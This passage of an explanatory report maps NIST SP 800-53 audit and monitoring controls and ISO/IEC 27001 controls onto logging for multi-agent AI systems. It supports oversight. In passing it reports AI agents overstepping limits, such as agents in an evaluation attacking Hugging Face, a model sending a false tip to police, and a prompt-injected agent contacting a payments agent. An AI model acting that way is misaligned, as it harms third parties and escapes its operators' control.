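The explanation is probably the most useful part of AU-2 for a firm with agents. The five-role firm might log every message but leave out file reads because there are so many. It would have to explain how it could investigate a note that the researcher saved and the payments agent opened an hour later. If it can't, it should log reads at least for the payments agent.

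AU-3 lists what each record must establish. The earlier example, a full record of the planner's instruction to the coder, would meet these requirements as follows.

| AU-3 item | Value for the delegation |
| :- | :- |
| Type of event | Delegation |
| When it occurred | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11.480 UTC |
| Where it occurred | Message broker, topic "build" |
| Source | planner-2 |
| Outcome | Delivered to coder-5 |
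| Identities associated with it | Depends on what the firm means by "who" |

AU-3 doesn't require log records to include the message's text, the event that led to the message or the authority that the planner passed on. AU-3(1), which is part of the moderate and high baselines, requires additional information, but the firm chooses what to add.

### Who did it?

Suppose the shop's manager asked for foreign prices, the planner passed the work to coder-5, and coder-5 then deleted a file of prices. The question of who deleted the file has at least five answers.

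| Answer | What an investigator learns | What remains unclear |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The shop's manager | Whose request started the work | Whether she wanted anything deleted |
| The account "shop-agents" | Which credential to revoke | Which agent used it |
| The coder role | Which permissions to review | Which copy of the coder acted |
| coder-5 | Whose inputs to examine | Who gave it the task |
| planner-2 | Where the instruction came from | Whether coder-5 went beyond it |

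AU-3 covers the identity of any individuals, subjects or other entities associated with the event, so one record could contain all five. But it doesn't require the record to distinguish between the person who asked, the agent that delegated and the agent that acted. A record that names only the shared account could arguably satisfy the control. The ordinary log of OpenAI's package store had this weakness.

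The firm can remove the ambiguity by using AU-3(1) to require separate fields for the person, the delegating agent and the acting instance. It also has to verify those identities. The closest control for this is IA-9, which covers identifying and authenticating services, but no baseline includes it.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has proposed a project on this problem. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the center would treat agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation under shared credentials, and it asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or tied to a task. An audit log needs both a permanent identity for the agent's role and a task-specific one for each instance.

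The same question arises with AU-10, on non-repudiation, which requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. FedRAMP's list of actions includes approving, sending and receiving data, which would cover most exchanges between agents. Digital signatures are the obvious technique, but they are not irrefutable, because someone else may have used the key. AU-10 also assumes that an individual is behind the process. If the planner starts a job every night without a request, the firm should name a person responsible for that job.

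### Which baselines require stronger protection

The basic controls on logging, review, time stamps, protection and retention apply at every impact level. Most of the stricter ones apply only to high-impact systems, and several useful ones aren't in any baseline.

| Control | Requirement | NIST baselines |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AU-5(2) | Real-time alerts for chosen logging failures | High |
| AU-5(4) | Full or partial shutdown when logging fails | None |
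| AU-6(3) | Comparison of records from different stores | Moderate and high |
| AU-9(1) | Hardware-enforced write-once media | None |
| AU-9(2) | Storage on a physically separate system or component | High |
| AU-9(3) | Cryptographic protection of integrity | High |
| AU-9(4) | Only certain privileged users can manage logging | Moderate and high |
| AU-10 | Non-repudiation | High |
| AU-12(1) | One system-wide trail with correlated times | High |
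| AU-16 | Coordination of audit information between organisations | None |
| SI-4(5) | Alerts on signs of compromise | Moderate and high |
| SI-4(12) | Automated alerts on chosen unusual activities | High |
| SI-4(13) | Profiles of normal traffic and events | None |
| SI-4(22) | Detection of unauthorised network services | High |

The moderate baseline doesn't include AU-9(3), the enhancement that most directly calls for cryptography on logs. The high baseline includes it, but AU-9(3) doesn't specify a technique. An older edition of the control, reproduced by STIG Viewer, gives signed hash functions as one example. A firm could meet AU-9(3) by signing a separate hash for each day's log file, but this wouldn't reveal the deletion of a whole day's file.

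Neither SP 800-53 nor ISO/IEC 27001 prescribes a hash chain for every log. ISO/IEC 27002 comes closest, as its guidance on protecting logs suggests considering cryptographic hashing, append-only files and public transparency files. FedRAMP's *Monitoring Logging and Auditing* (2026) requires centralised, tamper-resistant logging, which a firm could also provide in several ways.

Locked cloud storage doesn't clearly meet AU-9(1), because it enforces its locks in software. In its discussion of the enhancement, NIST gives recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs as examples of write-once media, and excludes media with a write-protection switch. Because no baseline requires AU-9(1), a firm can instead present locked storage as protection under the basic AU-9. The storage can also count towards AU-9(2) if it is physically separate from the system that runs the agents.

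### Failures, retention and records from other companies

AU-5 in NIST SP 800-53 requires an alert when the logging process fails. It wouldn't cover the tool calls missing from SWE-agent's records, because the logging worked as its developers had written it. Finding such gaps requires a second component that keeps its own record of the calls.

AU-5(4) allows a partial shutdown, so a firm could stop only the payments agent when its recorder fails and let the research agent continue. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published a voluntary joint guide, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guide recommends shutdown policies that cover monitoring failures, and a check that logging works before agents restart.

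AU-6 requires regular review of the records for unusual activity. AU-6(3) adds comparing records across different stores, which could include matching the sender's log with the receiver's. Under AU-8, the firm decides how precise time stamps must be, but they must use Coordinated Universal Time or a known offset from it. NIST has moved clock synchronisation to SC-45(1), so a firm that checks only the audit family could miss it.

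AU-11 lets the firm decide how long to keep records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, gives recent examples of late discovery. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police went unnoticed for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. A firm that deletes logs after 90 days would have lost its records of the start of the Google incident.

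AU-16 matters most when agents from different companies work together. It requires organisations to agree on how to coordinate audit information that passes between them. Its enhancements cover sharing agreements, preserving people's identities and removing those identities. The last two conflict, but a pseudonym that only the manager's own firm can link to a person could satisfy both.

Since no baseline includes AU-16, firms have to add it themselves. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025) adds it and also requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit information. Two companies could add AU-16 through a contract that specifies whose log is authoritative, how long each side keeps its records and how quickly it must hand them over.

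### Monitoring under SI-4

SI-4 requires monitoring for attacks and for unauthorised local, network and remote connections, as FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* sets out. The control is in every baseline. A message from the researcher to the payments agent could count as an unauthorised connection, but only if the firm has written down which agents may communicate.

SI-4(13) most closely matches a learned baseline. It requires a firm to analyse traffic and event patterns, profile the common ones and use the profiles to tune its monitoring. SI-4(12) covers automated alerts on activities the firm selects, which could include first-seen pairs and surges in delegation. *SI*, a third-party list of the controls, includes SI-4(12) and SI-4(22) among the enhancements that the high baseline adds.

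SI-4(22) would detect an unapproved message broker, but probably not a new use of an approved service, such as the message board in OpenAI's package store.

Two further enhancements are useful, though NIST's baselines omit them. SI-4(7) requires the least disruptive response to a suspicious event, such as holding one message instead of stopping a whole run. SI-4(9) requires testing the monitoring tools, which a firm could do by planting messages between agents that shouldn't communicate.

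### Four ISO controls

Control 8.15 in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 requires a firm to produce, store, protect and analyse logs of activities, faults and other relevant events. It covers much of what NIST SP 800-53 divides among AU-2, AU-3, AU-6, AU-9 and AU-12. ISO/IEC 27002 adds that even privileged users shouldn't be able to delete or switch off logs of their own activities. A firm should apply the same rule to its agents, particularly those that can run commands on the machine that stores the log.

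Control 8.16 requires organizations to monitor networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour and take suitable action. The guidance in ISO/IEC 27002 recommends establishing a baseline of normal behaviour and tuning alerts to limit false alarms. It therefore recommends for any firm what NIST puts in SI-4(13), which is outside NIST's control baselines. The two standards don't match exactly; *SI-04 Information System Monitoring Tools And Techniques*, a community reference page, links SI-4 to both 8.15 and 8.16.

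Control 8.17 requires clocks to follow approved time sources. Services from different cloud providers may not keep the same time, so the guidance recommends monitoring each clock and recording the difference. If the planner and the coder run on different clouds, the recorded difference could help an investigator correct the order of their log entries.

Control 5.28 requires procedures for identifying, collecting and preserving evidence. Under its guidance, a firm should be able to show that its records are complete and unaltered, that copies match the originals, and that the system worked correctly when it made the records. The modified version of aider that left out a model's reply would fail on completeness and correct operation, even though its hash chain verified.

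### What an auditor could inspect

Most of the techniques from earlier sections fit under existing controls. The table lists one reasonable way to meet each group of controls, and evidence an auditor could ask for.

| Controls | Technique | Evidence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AU-2, AU-12; ISO 8.15 | Logging of delegations, messages and reads from shared stores | The list of event types with its explanation, and the record of a test delegation |
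| AU-3, AU-3(1); ISO 8.15 | Separate fields for the person, delegating agent and acting instance | A random sample of actions traced back to a person or an approved job |
| AU-5 | Regular signals from every recorder, with an alert when they stop | The alert from a test in which someone stopped a recorder |
| AU-6, AU-6(3); ISO 8.15 | Matching of senders' and receivers' logs | Last month's mismatches and what caused them |
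| AU-8, AU-12(1), SC-45(1); ISO 8.17 | Synchronised clocks and links to parent events | Measured clock differences and one workflow put in order |
| AU-9, AU-9(2), AU-9(4); ISO 8.15 | Locked storage with separate administrators | Retention settings, the list of administrators and a failed attempt to delete a test record |
| AU-9(3); ISO 8.15 | Hash chain or Merkle tree with an outside witness | A successful check against a head that the auditor got from the witness |
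| AU-10 | Signed messages and receipts | Verified signatures and a list of who can use each key |
| AU-11; ISO 5.28 | Set retention periods and legal holds | One of the oldest records, retrieved and verified |
| AU-16; ISO 5.28 | Exchange of log heads and receipts between companies | The contract and one task reconstructed from both companies' logs |
| SI-4, SI-4(12), SI-4(13); ISO 8.16 | First-seen alerts and volume limits | The list of permitted pairs and the alert from a planted message |
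| SI-4(22); ISO 8.16 | Comparison of configured channels with approved ones | The alert from an unapproved test channel |

Tests are better evidence than screenshots of settings, because a correct setting doesn't show that the recorder or the alert works. An auditor should choose the sample, since a firm that picks its own examples can avoid the faulty ones.

### NIST's planned overlays for agents

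NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. An overlay could, for example, fill in the parameters that controls leave open and add AU-16 for every system in which agents from different organisations cooperate.

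The project was originally called COSAiS. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project COSIS, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", to comply with an executive order. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offers only the concept paper and a January 2026 outline for predictive AI. It lists no draft of either agent overlay.

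The proposed division between single agents and multi-agent systems could also leave a gap. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes multi-agent systems as several agents working together to achieve complex goals. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work alone, so a firm running a similar evaluation might reasonably choose the single-agent overlay. That overlay should therefore cover unplanned communication between agents.

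### The EU AI Act and ISO's work on AI logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months would have been long enough for all three late discoveries in the TechRadar piece. The Act's logging article doesn't require hash chains or write-once storage.

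An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The five-role firm's agents, which build a currency converter and pay a subscription, probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI systems, includes a control under which an organisation decides when to log events, with logging at least while the system is in use. ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. It includes a common model for describing events, which would make it easier for two companies to compare records.

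### Do agents need new controls?

NIST argues that the SP 800-53 controls and assessment processes organisations already have can form the common foundation for AI systems too. Its concept paper, as quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), acknowledges that AI brings distinct risks but proposes to address them with familiar controls. The Center for Internet Security's guides similarly extend existing controls to agents without requiring a new framework, according to Zawya's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides*.

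The opposing view is that agents create problems these frameworks weren't built to handle. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* cites NIST's requests for advice on agent security and identity as a sign of this. These requests are weak evidence that the existing controls fail, since NIST would also need advice to interpret those controls for agents.

The agencies' October 2026 guide provides a better argument. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guide defines a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. The firm's system is the source of such an incident, not the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Having this formal category might have led OpenAI's responders to treat the 27 June alert as an incident.

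However, the guide excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because it treats the attacker's text as an instruction. If a web page led the researcher to contact the payments agent, the event would fall outside the new category. Someone who receives the alert usually can't tell whether injected text caused the action, so a firm should respond the same way in both cases. The TechRadar piece also criticises this exclusion. It adds that the guide's list of what to monitor omits identity records, which the agents don't write themselves, such as records of access token use.

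For logs and alerts, the case for interpreting existing controls seems stronger than the case for writing new ones. The existing controls cover the main tasks, and firms can fill in the blanks with agent-specific choices. The baselines are the greater weakness. A firm that follows only the moderate baseline could leave out cryptographic protection of its logs, profiles of normal traffic, authentication between services and coordination with partners. An overlay could require all of these without new controls.

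The audit controls don't explicitly require a record of the authority that one agent gives another, or a second account of an agent's actions written from outside its harness. Both would be worth adding to the catalogue. AU-9(2) moves the log to another system, but the same harness may still write every entry. A firm can add the first requirement today through AU-3(1) and the second as a rule of its own. If it doesn't, an auditor who checks only the listed controls may have no reason to object.
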